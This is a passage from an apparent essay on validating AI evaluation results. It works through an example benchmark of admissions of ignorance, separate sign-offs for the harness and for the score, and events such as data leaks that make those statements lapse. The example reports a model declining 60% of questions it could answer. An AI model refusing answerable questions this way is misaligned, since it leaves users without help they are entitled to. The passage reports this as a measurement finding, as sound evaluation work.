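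> **Harness.** We validated version 1.0.1 of our harness, in the recorded installation, for counting how many of a named model's responses to our 400 questions admit ignorance under our written marking rule.
>
> *Evidence:* The harness met its five requirements in tests with a stand-in model whose correct scores we knew in advance. We resolved all deviations.
>
> *Limits:* We tested prepared responses and dropped calls, and other faults may remain. These tests are not evidence of what the score measures.
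>
> *Signed:* Head of software quality

The statement about the score would be separate:

> **Score.** The model admitted ignorance on 340 of 400 unanswerable questions (85%). We do not claim that this percentage measures honesty.
>
> *Evidence:* The model also declined 240 of 400 similar questions (60%) that it had answered correctly five times out of five when we told it to answer. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 points either side, so what the model knows does affect when it declines. But it also declines very often when it knows the answer.
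>
> *Limits:* The result applies to this version of the model, under its usual instructions, and to questions like ours. We have not tested questions that have answers the model doesn't know, or conversations with customers. Nobody should choose between models on the 85% alone.
>
> *Signed:* A measurement specialist who did not build the test

The statement about the score doesn't support the conclusion the developer wanted, but it is still useful. A customer-service manager can learn from it that the model is likely to refuse many questions it could answer. If the developer had never tested the model on the answerable questions, an honest statement would be "We have no evidence that this score measures honesty." A small company without a measurement specialist can leave the second signature blank and explain why, which is better than asking the software reviewer to sign for both claims.

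The limits should mention how people will use the model. The Princeton researchers recommend qualifying a claim according to whether the model will work alone or with a person checking it, since 90% accuracy may be good enough for an assistant and too low for an unsupervised system. They also advise against presenting one run as proof of a reliable ability. The developer's 85% comes from one run, so the specialist could reasonably ask for several more before signing.

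Mukundan and colleagues propose a much fuller document of this kind for AI systems that make claims about people. In their "Validity Case", an institution states the claim it relies on, the evidence and assumptions behind it, the limits on its use, and which provider, deployer and assessor are responsible. They warn that a limit recorded only in technical documentation may have little effect on what people do with the output. If the developer's dashboard calls the 85% an "honesty score", few of the staff who use it will remember the limits in the report. The label "Admissions of ignorance, 400 unanswerable questions" would be much safer, though uglier.

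Signing two statements could also become a formality. Mukundan and colleagues admit that their proposal still needs testing, and that a completed template alone gives no assurance. As a precaution, each signatory could write down, before seeing the results, what would make them refuse to sign. The software reviewer could refuse if stand-in responses that should score 65.0% produced any other score. The measurement specialist could refuse to support the word "honest" if the model declined more than 10% of the questions it can answer. The 10% limit is debatable, but at 60% the specialist would easily have decided to refuse.

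### What makes each statement lapse

The two statements also go out of date for different reasons:

| Event | Statement about the harness | Statement about the score |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changes the grading code | Reopen it and repeat the affected tests | Reopen it if any marks change |
| A software library gets an update | Reopen it and rerun the stand-in model | Keep it if the stored responses get the same marks |
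| A new version of the model arrives | Keep it, after checking the connection and the recorded version | Reopen it |
| The questions leak into training data | Keep it | Reopen it |
| Staff use the score for a new decision | Review the intended use and risk assessment, even if the code stays the same | Reopen it |
| Somebody finds the ferryman's diary | Reopen it when the question file changes | Reopen it for the affected question |
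| A study shows that scores mostly reflect a habit of declining | Keep it | Reopen it |

In the last case, the harness, questions, model and use haven't changed, but people have learned something about what the score measures.

A new setting can have a similar effect. Goos and colleagues checked measures that many laboratories had used with different groups of people. Some measures passed in some laboratories, but they rarely passed in all of them. Flake and colleagues give an example of a new use, in which researchers sometimes borrow a few questions from the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate study. The wording stays the same, but the evidence for using the full exam in admissions probably doesn't carry over to using a few of its questions in an experiment.

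Change control won't catch most of the events that undermine the interpretation, so the developer needs to list them in advance and assign someone to watch for them. Mukundan and colleagues similarly want institutions to specify which changes require revalidation, such as a new model, patient population or workflow, and to name who can suspend use. For the 400 questions, the simplest rule is that the statement about the score covers one version of the model and expires when the next one arrives.

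Developers have to search actively for leaks. Suppose a new model scores 99% on the 400 questions, and the developer tests it on 100 new ones that have never been shared outside the company. This time, 72 of its answers admit ignorance. If the questions are independent, the gap of 27 percentage points has a standard error of about 4.5, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The new questions might just be less obviously unanswerable, so the developer also gives both sets to an older model from before the suspected leak. If the older model scores about the same on each, the new one has probably learned the original questions. The developer should then withdraw the statement about the new model's score, but can leave the statement about the harness as it is.
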